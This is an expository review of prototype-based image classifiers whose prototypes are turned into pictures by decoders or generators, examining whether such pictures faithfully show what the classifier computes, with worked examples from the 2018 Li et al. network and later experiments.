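# Prototype classifiers whose prototypes are generated as images: decoders, variational autoencoders and invertible networks

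## From training images to generated prototypes

A prototype classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an input by comparing it with reference points called prototypes and favoring the class whose prototypes are closest. Li, Rudolf and colleagues point out in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) that two standard statistical methods fit this description. A k-nearest-neighbor model keeps every training example as a prototype, while a Gaussian mixture model keeps only the means of a fixed number of clusters. In image recognition, a neural network usually learns the prototypes during training. Prototype classifiers are appealing because their labels can be explained in a form people use themselves, such as "this bird looks like that sparrow."

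Explaining a classification by saying that a bird looks like "that sparrow" requires a picture of the sparrow, but the network stores the prototype only as a list of numbers. Most designs show the training image or patch whose representation is closest to those numbers. Fewer designs generate a picture from the numbers, using a decoder, a variational autoencoder, an invertible network or a separate image generator. The generated picture may show the information the classifier uses, or it may only be a convincing example of the class, and people can't tell which by looking at it.

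### From image to class probabilities

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) give a simple form of the computation in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018. Their design also had a decoder. First, an encoder f, which is part of the network, turns an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x). The space of all such lists is the latent space. For handwritten digits, their encoder reduced 784 pixel values to 40 numbers. Comparing raw pixels tends to work badly because shifting a digit sideways a little changes most of its pixels. But training can shape the latent space so that images of one class end up near each other.

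Each prototype p is a point in the same space as z. The prototype layer computes the squared distance ‖z − p‖² from the encoded image to every prototype. A final layer gives each class a score, a weighted sum of those distances. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with one prototype each. Each class has a weight of −1 on its own prototype and 0 on the other. If an image is at squared distance 0.5 from A's prototype and 3 from B's, the scores are −0.5 for A and −3 for B. Since e^−0.5 is about 0.607 and e^−3 is about 0.050, the probability of class A is 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.050), or about 92%. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 2.5, so an image at squared distances 10.5 and 13 would also get 92% for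 A, although it resembles neither prototype closely.

With these fixed weights, the nearest prototype always determines the predicted class. Usually the network learns the weights instead, and then every distance can affect every class. Many later designs also convert distance into a similarity score that increases as the image gets closer to the prototype, so a strong tie between a prototype and a class is represented by a large positive weight instead of a large negative one.

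Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, use a penguin example to show how learned weights affect an explanation. Their imaginary classifier has five prototypes, which they label for the reader's convenience: an emperor penguin's beak, its yellow neck patch, a black back with a white belly, a royal penguin's beak, and the royal's yellow crests. The weights toward "emperor" are 10, 10, 7, 0 and 0, and those toward "royal" are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15. One image has similarities of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2 to the five prototypes, which gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. A second image has similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, which gives 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The royal beak is the closest match in both images, so an explanation that shows only the top prototype is identical for two different labels, even if the picture of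 that prototype is accurate.

A prototype can also be a probability distribution instead of a point. In the Gaussian version that Li and colleagues' overview describes, each prototype has a mean and a covariance, and a broad distribution can respond strongly to an image some distance from its mean. A picture of the mean doesn't show how broad the distribution is.

### Two ways to get a picture

A reader can use the 40 numbers of a digit prototype to check the arithmetic, but not to see what the image is being compared with, because no single coordinate has to correspond to a loop or a stroke. *ProtoSemImage* (2026), a paper on document classification, is motivated by this problem and makes the prototype itself an image, in the same color space it uses to render documents. Most designs keep the prototype in latent space and have to find an image to represent it.

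One solution is to show the nearest training image. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet. Its encoder produces a grid of latent vectors, 7 by 7 in the bird experiments. The network compares each prototype with single cells of the grid, so a prototype stands for a part such as a head or a wing bar. During training, a step called projection periodically replaces every prototype with the encoding of the nearest training patch from the same class. Because projection moves the prototype instead of only displaying a neighbor, the classifier then compares new images with the encoding of an actual training patch. Chen and colleagues also wanted to remove the decoder, which in their account failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs.

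The other solution is to generate the picture. The simplest way is to use a decoder, a network trained to turn a point in latent space back into an image. An encoder and a decoder trained together form an autoencoder. The encoder compresses each training image to a point, the decoder rebuilds an image from that point, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. The trained decoder can then produce an image from any point with the right number of dimensions, including a prototype that doesn't exactly match any training image.

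Reconstruction training tests the decoder only on encodings of real images, so a prototype in an empty region of latent space may decode to a blur, or to an image that looks realistic although nothing in training ensured it would. The decoder also needs a complete encoding as input. A prototype with the dimensions of the whole encoder output can be decoded directly, but a ProtoPNet prototype fills only one cell of a 7-by-7 grid and the other 48 are missing, which is why designs with decoders have mostly used prototypes of entire images.

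### Faithful and plausible

A classifier of this kind computes its output by comparing the input with prototypes, so an explanation based on that comparison is faithful to the computation. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) identify the visualization of the prototypes as the only part of the explanation that is not faithful by design. They were writing about patches from training images. A generated picture seems more likely to be unfaithful, because it also depends on a second set of learned weights.

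A picture is faithful if it correctly shows what the classifier computes with, and plausible if it looks to a person like a real member of a class. Research on other kinds of explanation draws the same distinction. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg with formally stating it. They link plausibility to human satisfaction and faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning.

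Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, show that a classifier can confidently assign a generated image to a class the image doesn't resemble. They trained a small digit classifier and used three existing methods to alter an image of a 9 until the classifier labeled it a 7. The first method changed the image as little as possible, and its output is almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The second produced what looks like an adversarial example, an image whose changes make a network misclassify it without changing what a person sees. The third searched the latent space of a separate generative model and produced an image that looks much more like a 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

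The third picture is the most plausible, but its plausibility comes from the generative model, and it is unclear how much of the 7 reflects anything the classifier has learned. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore call an image plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. The standard for faithfulness is stricter for a prototype, because the picture has to match one particular point or distribution, not just the class as a whole. A renderer that returned the same tidy 7 for every prototype of class 7 would produce plausible pictures that carried no information about where the prototypes lie.

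Conversely, an image can closely match a network's late-stage activations and still be unrecognizable to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations at a chosen stage of a network closely matched those for a real photograph. They did this for ten image-recognition networks and asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. For images matched at late stages, people scored close to chance, and many of the images looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the photographs. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms the result for single networks, but also finds that images matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognizable.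 At least part of the noise therefore seems to come from quirks of the individual network.

For generated prototypes this matters a good deal. An ordinary encoder sends many different images to nearly the same point, some of them natural and some of them static. The prototype alone does not settle which one to display, so the renderer has to choose, and a renderer trained on real images will tend to choose something that looks real. (Invertible networks are different, because there each point belongs to exactly one image.)

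### Three checks

**Round-trip error.** Write g for the renderer, whether it is a decoder, an inverse network or an image generator. Generate the picture g(p), put it through the encoder, and measure how far it lands from the prototype:

‖f(g(p)) − p‖

A round-trip error of zero means that the classifier encodes the prototype's picture exactly where the prototype lies. Other values have to be compared with distances in the same latent space, because rescaling the space rescales the error. In the two-class example, the image lay about 0.7 from one prototype and 1.7 from the other (the square roots of 0.5 and 3). A round-trip error of 0.05 would be small by comparison, but an error of 2 would put the prototype's own picture farther from the prototype than the input image was from either prototype.

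A large error counts against the picture, but a small one is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to draw images from the latent space of a fixed classifier, partly by minimizing this same distance. The average errors were 0.012 on digits, 0.013 on clothing and 0.085 on blood cells. Yet when they moved clothing images just across a decision boundary, two of their three examples were adversarial. The classifier switched from coat to shirt in one and from sneaker to boot in the other, with no corresponding visible change. The averages don't show how small the error was for those images. Still, a generator trained against the encoder can learn patterns that the encoder detects and people miss.

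The same problem could arise with text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one network describes a model's internal state in words and a second network rebuilds the state from the description. The first network could learn a code that the second decodes perfectly but no human can read.

**Agreement between visual class and functional class.** The visual class, a term from Li, Liu and colleagues, is the class a person sees in the generated prototype. The functional class is the one whose score rises most, according to the weights, as an input gets closer to the prototype. If the final layer works on distances, this is the class with the most negative weight. The two can disagree, as they do for one of the 15 digit prototypes in the 2017 paper. It looks like a 2, but its weight is −2.69 for class 2, −4.14 for class 8 and −4.82 for class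 7, so its functional class is 7. A user who took it for the network's idea of a 2 would misread the decision. Checking for agreement is easy but rather coarse, since a renderer that drew the same stock 7 for every prototype of class 7 would always pass.

Editing an image can test whether a feature shown in a prototype matters to the classification. If the closed loop in a prototype of a 6 matters, opening the loop in an input image should move that image's encoding away from the prototype and lower the score for 6. If neither changes, the loop is irrelevant to the classification. One can also edit the generated prototype itself, encode it again and see whether it has moved.

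Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, ran a test of this kind on a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species. They altered an image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and recorded how much its similarity to each prototype fell. One prototype patch seemed to show webbed feet, but changing the shape hardly reduced the similarity, and changing the hue reduced it most. The images from another species that scored highest on this prototype had red feet. Another patch seemed to show a red eye, but changing the hue had a rather small effect, and the closest matches were birds with dark and light stripes around the eye.

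Both prototypes encoded real training patches from the right species, so they would have passed both of the other checks, but a viewer would still have named the wrong feature. Generated prototypes can mislead in the same way, and the renderer may also add misleading details.

The test is easy to do badly. Nauta and Seifert note that covering one tire of a car proves little if the prototype can match the other three. Heavy masking also produces images unlike any in the training data, on which a network may behave erratically, and the shape of the mask can itself reveal the class. Nauta and colleagues kept their edits modest and tuned all five types to shift the encodings by the same average amount. Otherwise, a drastic change of hue would make color look important just because the change was large.

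## The 2018 prototype classifier with a decoder

Li and colleagues wanted a network whose explanations would come from the same computation as its labels. They combined an autoencoder with a prototype layer, trained the two together, and used the decoder to turn each prototype into an image. In *ProtoGMVAE*, Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026) trace later designs based on variational autoencoders back to this network. Li and colleagues' network already had many of the difficulties with generated prototypes.

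### The network

For handwritten digits, the encoder has four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The filters move two positions at a time, so each layer roughly halves the width and height. A 28-by-28 image shrinks to a grid of 14 by 14, then 7 by 7, 4 by 4 and 2 by 2. Each of the four cells in the last grid holds ten numbers, which gives the 40 numbers of the latent space. The decoder has four layers that enlarge the grid back to 28 by 28.

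Every layer ends with the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. All encodings therefore lie inside a 40-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Li and colleagues chose the sigmoid partly because it made it easy to start the 15 prototypes at random points in the cube.

The final layer multiplies the 15 squared distances by a matrix W, which has one weight for every pair of prototype and class, to get the ten scores that go into the softmax. The decoder draws a prototype from its 40 numbers, arranged in the same 2-by-2 grid. After training, the decoder is used only for this, so deleting it would not change any predicted label.

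### Four losses

Training adjusts the encoder, decoder, prototypes and W together to reduce a weighted sum of four losses. Here xᵢ is the i-th of n training images, yᵢ is its label, and pⱼ is the j-th of m prototypes.

E = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

This is the cross-entropy loss, where P is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. An image adds 0.08 to the sum if that probability is 92%, but 4.6 if it is 1%. E is the only loss that depends on the labels or on W.

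R = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

The reconstruction loss R compares each image with the decoder's copy of it. It forces the 40-number code to keep enough information to redraw the image, including details irrelevant to the label. R and E can conflict because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, two images that look alike sometimes belong to different classes, so a code that suits reconstruction may not suit classification. For this reason, their network classifies in a separate space, whereas the 2018 network uses one code for both.

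R1 = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

R1 penalizes the distance between each prototype and the encoding of its closest training image, which pulls every prototype toward at least one real example. It is gentler than the projection step that Chen and colleagues adopted when they moved to training patches, because it brings the prototype closer to a training encoding without placing it exactly there.

R2 = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

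R2 does the reverse, finding the closest prototype to each training image. It pulls every image toward some prototype, so the encodings form clusters around the prototypes. It also pulls on the prototypes. If a prototype is the closest one for a certain group of images, R2 is lowest when the prototype lies at the average of their encodings. (This is the same objective as in k-means, a standard clustering method.)

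For the digits, Li and colleagues multiplied R, R1 and R2 by 0.05 each and added them to E. Searching all 55,000 training images for the one closest to each prototype would have been slow, so at each step they searched only the 250 images in the current batch. The image that training moves a prototype toward therefore changes from one step to the next.

None of the losses ties a prototype to a class. R1 only requires each prototype to lie close to a training image, which can be of any digit, and training on E can then set the prototype's ten weights to whatever values improve accuracy. R measures the error when an image is encoded and decoded again, but no loss measures how far a prototype moves in latent space when it is decoded and the resulting image is encoded.

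### Accuracy on digits, cars and clothes

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network reached a test accuracy of 99.22%. Li and colleagues then trained two reduced versions. The first replaced the prototype layer with an ordinary layer of the same size and reached 99.24%. The second also removed the decoder and used a different function in place of the sigmoid, and it reached 99.23%. On the 10,000 test images, the three networks made 78, 76 and 77 mistakes, and differences that small are noise.

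The second study used computer-rendered color images of cars, 64 pixels on each side. The label was the viewing angle, from −75° to 75° in steps of 15°, which makes 11 classes, and the network had 11 prototypes. Its test accuracy was 93.5%, against 94.2% for a version without the decoder and prototype layer. That is a difference of one image (144 correct instead of 145), because the test set contained only 14 cars at 11 angles, or 154 images. The gap was wider on the training images, at 98.2% against 99.8%. Li and colleagues thought that R1 and R2 helped to prevent overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. The car results are compatible with that, but the test set is too small to establish it.

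On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, the digit network reached 89.95% accuracy after retraining. Li and colleagues compared this with figures of 87.6% to 92.5% on the dataset's website for conventional networks of similar complexity, but did not report a reduced version of their own network. Blanchard and colleagues tested three more recent models with decodable prototypes. These did a little better on Fashion-MNIST, with accuracies of 91.6% to 91.9%, and reached 99.1% to 99.4% on MNIST.

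The prototype layer reduces accuracy only slightly, at least on small images of single objects. These figures don't measure the quality of the decoded prototype images, because the classifier doesn't use the decoder to produce labels.

### The cars without R1 and R2

Li and colleagues used the car images to test what R1 and R2 contribute. With both losses, the 11 decoded prototypes looked like cars. When they removed R1, either alone or together with R2, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. When they removed only R2, some of the prototypes resembled each other and the set no longer covered the full range of inputs.

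So R1 seems to make the decoded prototypes realistic. Without it, minimizing E can move a prototype into a part of the latent space that contains no encoded training images, because a distant prototype can separate the classes as well as a nearby one. The decoder has not been trained on points in that region.

The unrealistic pictures were not necessarily less faithful. A classifier trained without R1 may compare images with points that correspond to no car, and a picture that doesn't look like a car would then correctly show this. R1 changes the classifier so that it computes with points the decoder is more likely to turn into realistic pictures. This is more honest than retouching the pictures afterwards, but the ablation only establishes that they became more plausible. Testing whether they became more faithful would have required encoding them again.

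Li and colleagues claim that R2, by giving every image a nearby prototype, forces the network to classify with nearby prototypes. This is a direct claim about faithfulness. R2 does give every image a nearby prototype, but whether the network classifies with nearby prototypes depends on W, which R2 doesn't constrain.

### Reading the weight matrix

Each weight in W is the change in a class's score for every extra unit of squared distance from a prototype. The table gives the weights for two of the 15 digit prototypes.

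| Class | Prototype that looks like a 4 | Last prototype, which looks like a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.06 | −1.31 |
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.62 |
| 2 | 0.96 | −2.69 |
| 3 | 4.35 | 0.96 |
| 4 | −21.75 | 2.36 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 1.42 | 2.76 |
| 7 | −1.27 | −4.82 |
| 8 | 1.64 | −4.14 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 4.95 |

The weights for the prototype that looks like a 4 are easy to interpret. If an image is one unit away from it, the image's score for class 4 falls by 21.75 and its scores for most other classes rise slightly. A real 4 lies close to the prototype, so it avoids most of this penalty. Fourteen of the 15 prototypes follow this pattern. Their most negative weight, between −8.78 and −25.66, is for the class they look like.

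Li and colleagues give the 15 squared distances between one test image of a 6 and the prototypes. The three smallest, 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41, are to the three prototypes that look like 6s. Multiplying the distances by the published weights and adding the results gives class 6 a score of about 24.3. The next highest score is about 10.2, for class 0, so the softmax gives class 6 a probability close to 1.

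The three 6 prototypes contribute −9.2 to the winning score. Their weights for class 6 are negative, so they can only subtract from the score, and their closeness to the image keeps the subtraction small. The other 12 prototypes contribute +33.6, because the image is some distance from a 9, two 3s, a 7 and so on, all of which have positive weights for class 6. "It looks like this 6" correctly describes part of the calculation, but it leaves out the positive contribution from not looking like other digits. Because W can take any values, distant prototypes can also affect the score, regardless of R2.

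The last prototype has a visual class of 2 and a functional class of 7. Li and colleagues described it as shared by classes 2, 7 and 8. They explained that the 2 resembles a 7 if its tail is hidden, and an 8 if its upper-left end is joined to its lower-right end.

Only differences between class scores affect the probabilities, so the weights in this column matter only relative to each other. The largest difference is between 7 and 9. Moving an image one unit closer to the prototype, with its other distances held fixed, raises the score for 7 by 9.77 relative to 9. It also raises the score for 7 by 2.13 relative to 2, which multiplies the odds of 7 against 2 by about 8, even though the prototype looks like a 2. In practice the other distances don't stay fixed. A real 2 near this prototype is probably also near the two other prototypes that look like 2s, which have much stronger weights for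 class 2 (−8.78 and −13.31), so the network can still label it correctly.

The visual explanation may be right, but Li and colleagues did not test it. They could have erased the tail and encoded the result, or reported how close real 7s and 8s come to the prototype. The prototype may instead lie between several clusters of digits, where it mainly helps separate 7s and 8s from 9s, and the decoder may draw a 2 because some 2s happen to be the nearest training examples. In that case the tail and the open loop would be irrelevant.

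The mismatch came to light because Li and colleagues printed the whole matrix. It is not unique to their network. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) later found a prototype that was clearly a 0 but whose weights favored the class of all other digits.

### Does accurate reconstruction make the pictures faithful?

Li and colleagues give two reasons to trust the decoded prototypes. First, the autoencoder reconstructs images well, which they take as evidence that the decoder also renders the prototypes faithfully. Second, the decoder is a continuous function, so points that are very close together should decode to similar images. A prototype that R1 has pulled close to the encoding of a training image should therefore decode to something like that image.

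The average reconstruction error on the training digits was 4.22 per image, measured as the sum of squared differences over 784 pixels. That is 0.0054 per pixel, and its square root gives a typical error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. This is a good result, but it makes the decoder look somewhat better than it is, because most of a digit image is empty background and easy to copy. If all of the error fell on a fifth of the pixels, the typical error there would be about 0.16.

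A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues measured the error on encoded training images. A prototype is not the encoding of any image, unless R1 has moved it exactly onto one, so there is no original to compare its decoded picture with. The error indicates how well the decoder works at the 55,000 points it was trained on, not at the 15 prototypes.

The continuity meant to bridge the gap guarantees only that the picture changes little when the point moves a small enough distance, and that distance may be arbitrarily small. A useful guarantee needs a limit on how fast the decoder's output changes, which is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant. *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (Liu, Williams and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input.

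With such a number, the argument can be made exact. Let x be the training image closest to a prototype p in latent space, let d be the distance from p to the encoding of x, and let r be the distance between x and its reconstruction. Then

‖g(p) − x‖ ≤ K·d + r

The typical value of r is about 2, the square root of 4.22. Li and colleagues report neither d nor K. If d is 0.1 and K is 10, the prototype's position adds at most 1 to the difference between its picture and the training image. With the same d and a K of 100, it could add as much as 10, which is equivalent to switching 100 of the 784 pixels from black to white and is more than enough to turn one digit into another.

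Any trained decoder of this type has some finite K, but nothing in the four losses keeps it small. *Ensuring Topological Data-Structure Preservation under Autoencoder Compression* (2023) points out that a small change in a latent code can greatly alter the reconstruction unless training includes an additional control. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on digits by training an ordinary autoencoder to output a digit's shape as a distance map, then shifting the latent code in the direction that did the most damage. In their example, the shift completely destroyed a 0. Adding a penalty on the Lipschitz constant roughly halved both the average and the worst damage. There is no reason to think that training displaces prototypes in the worst possible direction, but the experiment shows that continuity alone offers little protection, even for simple images.

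R1 doesn't settle the matter, because d depends on the scale of the latent space. *Least Volume Analysis* (2024) describes how an autoencoder can shrink all its latent distances toward zero without learning anything, as long as its decoder can be steep enough to compensate. In the 2018 network, shrinking every encoding and prototype tenfold would divide R1 and R2 by 100, but a decoder ten times as steep and a matrix W with weights 100 times as large would leave the pictures and labels unchanged. The sigmoid limits how large latent distances can get but doesn't stop them from shrinking. They seem to have contracted somewhat, since two random points in a 40-dimensional cube of side 1 have an average squared distance of about 6.7, while the test image of a 6 was within 1.7 of all 15 prototypes.

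Suppose, though, that K is modest and the picture really does resemble the training image x. The picture is faithful only if the classifier would also encode it near the prototype, and that depends on the encoder. If M is the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the round-trip error satisfies

‖f(g(p)) − p‖ ≤ M·(K·d + r) + d

Even when the prototype coincides with a training encoding (d = 0), the bound is still M times r. The decoder's copy of the training image is slightly imperfect, and the encoder may be sensitive to the imperfections. The test 6 lay about 0.39 from its nearest prototype (the square root of 0.15). With r at about 2, an M of only 0.2 would allow a round-trip error about as large. Image encoders can be very sensitive. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that crafted noise can distort ProtoPNet's comparisons, and so can the faint traces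 left by ordinary JPEG compression.

These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors could be far smaller. Low reconstruction error and continuity don't establish that the digit prototypes are faithful, but they may well be. Most of them look like the class that their weights favor, which would be unlikely if the decoder drew them at random.

### Average colors and missing stripes

The cars in the training set have different colors, but all 11 decoded prototypes have the same average color. Li and colleagues concluded that color was not important for the network's prediction of the car's angle.

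The conclusion is probably true, because every car in the dataset appears at all 11 angles, so its color carries no information about the label. But the average color of the prototypes is poor evidence for the conclusion, since each prototype may lie between the encodings of differently colored cars.

The losses make this rather likely. Suppose that each prototype represents the 169 training cars at one angle. R2 pulls it toward the average of their encodings, and R1 pulls it toward the nearest encoding. With 11 prototypes that each represent an eleventh of the images, the two pulls are equally strong if R1 and R2 are weighted equally, as they were for the digits. Without the other losses, the prototype would settle halfway between the average and the nearest encoding. If Li and colleagues again looked for the nearest example only within the current batch, R1 would pull toward different cars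 at different steps, which would bring the prototype even closer to the average. Decoding a point between the encodings of red, white and blue cars could easily produce a car of average color, even if the latent space recorded every car's color precisely.

The car encoder also had room to record color, since the layer sizes imply that it produced about 1,690 numbers per image, and R penalized every error in color. Reconstructions of individual cars would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper shows reconstructions only for digits. If the encoder had discarded color, the decoder would have to give every reconstructed car roughly the same average color, since that is the best guess under a squared error. If the reconstructions kept their colors, the average color of the prototypes would come from their positions in the latent space.

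However, colored reconstructions would not show that color affects the label. An unusual color might move a car away from all 11 prototypes by about the same amount. With one prototype per class and equal weights, this would lower every class score about equally and leave the probabilities almost unchanged. A direct test is to recolor a car and see whether its distances and scores change. Nauta and colleagues later ran such tests on ProtoPNet, and *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) notes that the method alters the entire image and doesn't require knowing which patch a prototype refers to. It therefore suits prototypes of whole images.

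The decoded prototypes of clothes lack stripes, collars and texture. Li and colleagues inferred that a garment's outline is more useful for classification than its fine detail, but an autoencoder that compresses 784 pixels to 40 numbers will lose fine detail even if it isn't trained to classify.

Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, propose a control for this. They train a decoder on the internal activations of a finished classifier, and a reference autoencoder with the same architecture only for reconstruction. If a detail is missing from both sets of pictures, the decoder or the size of the code may be the cause. If it is missing only from the classifier's pictures, the classifier probably discarded it. On Fashion-MNIST, for one layer of a conventional classifier, the reference pictures were similar to the originals, while the classifier's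 pictures often differed in pattern and texture. This result gives the outline theory some independent support, although it comes from a different network with a different code. The right control for the 2018 network would be an autoencoder with 40 latent numbers and no classification loss, which Li and colleagues did not include among their reduced versions.

Schneider and Vlachos also inspected the 2018 prototypes and found that they didn't look like typical members of their classes, which complicates the idea that they are averages. The 7 had several small, uncommon marks, and the handbag had a distinctly shorter handle than the average of about 100 handbags they inspected in the dataset. Both resembled seemingly random individual examples. R1 may have influenced the digit and clothing prototypes more than the calculation for the cars suggests, or the prototypes may be mixtures that keep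 some features of one example. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that a short handle matters to the classifier, for the same reason that it is unwise to assume that color doesn't.

### The objection to activation maximization

Li and colleagues presented their design as an alternative to activation maximization, an older way of getting pictures out of a trained network. That method starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the response of one chosen unit. The results tend to be gray and hard to interpret, so researchers add a regularizer that favors natural-looking images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used an image generator as the regularizer and obtained much more recognizable pictures.

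Li and colleagues objected that such a picture combines what the network computes with a strong prior that was not part of the network's training. If a generator has learned what birds look like, a feather in the picture may come from the network or from the generator, and the viewer cannot tell which.

Li and colleagues' objection is a good one, but it partly applies to their own decoder, which also learned from real images and fills in strokes and outlines that the prototype may not determine. The main difference is that they trained their decoder together with the classifier. R shapes the encoder that the classifier uses, and R1 moves the prototypes toward parts of the latent space that the decoder was trained on, so training for realistic images affects the classifier's computation as well as the decoded pictures.

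Activation maximization is safer in one respect. The search passes every candidate image through the network and changes it to increase the unit's response, so the final image does excite the unit it is meant to represent, however much the regularizer has embellished it. The 2018 design does not pass decoded prototypes back through the encoder. For the digits, this would have required encoding 15 small images and measuring each one's distance from its prototype.

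## Experiments that change the prototypes and look at the pictures again

Changing a prototype and decoding it again can show what the decoded picture depends on. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu copied, froze and randomized the prototypes of networks that classify handwritten digits. In *AutoProtoNet*, Sandoval-Segura and Lawson (2022) had a person correct a bad prototype while looking at pictures of it.

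### Four layers of prototypes

García-Cuesta and colleagues kept the losses of the 2018 network but stacked several prototype layers. The first encoder turns a digit into 15 numbers, and the first prototype layer computes the squared distances from that point to 20 prototypes. A second encoder compresses the 20 distances to 10 numbers, a second prototype layer measures distances in this new space, and so on up to the fourth layer. Only the last set of distances goes into the class scores. A prototype in layer 4 is several steps removed from an image, because it stands for a pattern of distances to the prototypes in layer 3, which stand for patterns of distances to those in layer 2.

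To draw such a prototype, the network has to undo these steps. A decoder first turns the layer-4 prototype into an estimated list of distances to the layer-3 prototypes. An algorithm then looks for the point in layer 3's space that lies at those distances, much as a GPS receiver works out its position from its distances to several satellites. If no point matches all the distances, the algorithm takes the one that fits them best. The process repeats down to layer 1, where an ordinary decoder draws the image.

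The four-layer network reached a test accuracy of 98.05% on MNIST, making 195 mistakes on 10,000 images. The 2018 network made 78, but it had the advantage of training on randomly distorted copies of the digits. The layer-1 prototypes decoded to clear digits and the layer-2 prototypes to rough outlines. The pictures from layers 3 and 4 were nearly indistinguishable, differing only slightly in brightness.

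Layer 4 is the layer the class scores depend on, so its pictures are the ones an explanation would need. Suppose that two of its prototypes, p and q, decoded to exactly the same image. The encoder would send that image to a single point, which can't be close to both prototypes unless they are close to each other. By the triangle inequality, the two round-trip errors would satisfy

‖f(g(p)) − p‖ + ‖f(g(q)) − q‖ ≥ ‖p − q‖

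so at least one of them would be half the distance between the prototypes or more. The actual pictures were not quite identical, and a sensitive encoder might still separate them by their brightness. In that case the pictures could pass the round-trip check, but a person still couldn't see what distinguishes one prototype from another.

García-Cuesta and colleagues think that the deep prototypes really are mixtures, because each layer has to combine features from the one before. That may be right, but the drawing procedure could also be losing information. In layer 1, a point has 15 coordinates, so 16 distances are normally enough to locate it, and the algorithm has 20. If the decoder's estimates of these distances are even slightly inconsistent, no point fits all 20 and the algorithm can only find an approximate one. A layer-4 prototype goes through three rounds of this before it becomes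 an image.

### Freezing random prototypes

García-Cuesta and colleagues next copied the prototypes from layer 4 into a new network with only one prototype layer, froze them, and trained a new autoencoder and new class weights around them. They call this distillation, though the word usually means training a small model to imitate a large one. The new network was about as accurate as the old one, and the same prototypes now decoded to recognizable digits. This suggests that the blur in the earlier pictures did not come from the values of the layer-4 prototypes.

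To test whether the copied prototypes had contributed anything, they repeated the experiment with random prototypes, also frozen before training. The network again reached comparable accuracy, although they had expected this to work less well, and the random prototypes decoded to sharp digits. They give no exact figure for the accuracy.

When the prototypes can't move, the encoder can still reduce R1 and R2 by moving the encoded images toward them. It therefore learns to place some digits near each random point, while the classification loss favors keeping different classes apart. The reconstruction loss trains the decoder to redraw those digits. If a random point decodes to a sharp 3, it's probably because the encoder learned to put 3s around it, and after another training run the same coordinates might decode to a 7.

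Earlier work had found that a network can adapt to fixed targets in this way. *Fix your classifier* (2018) replaced the learned last layer of an image classifier with a fixed one. Validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, stayed the same, although the training error was considerably higher.

More recently, Tao, Won and Choi (2026), in *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, also tested whether it matters which prototype belongs to which class. The system they studied recognizes objects partly by comparing them with prototypes computed from 3D scans. Each prototype is a list of 45 numbers describing an object's shape, and a small trained network maps image features into the same space. They replaced the prototypes with those of random made-up shapes, or shuffled them so that every object had another object's prototype, and retrained the small network each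 time. On 28 industrial parts, the complete system was 59.1% accurate with the real prototypes, 58.8% with the random ones and 58.6% with the shuffled ones. On 28 household objects, the figures were 42.1%, 42.4% and 42.3%.

The system has no decoder, but these results support the same explanation. The small network can learn to map pictures of a gear to whatever point the system uses for "gear", even if that point describes a screw. Tao and colleagues also shuffled a second set of prototypes, which were averages of image features. The system compared new images with these directly, so no network could adapt to the shuffling, and accuracy on the industrial parts fell from 56.0% to 1.3%. The real shapes may sometimes help a little even after retraining. On the household objects, the small network alone was 2.8 percentage points more accurate with real prototypes than with shuffled ones, but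 the advantage disappeared in the complete system and when they used a different model to extract the image features.

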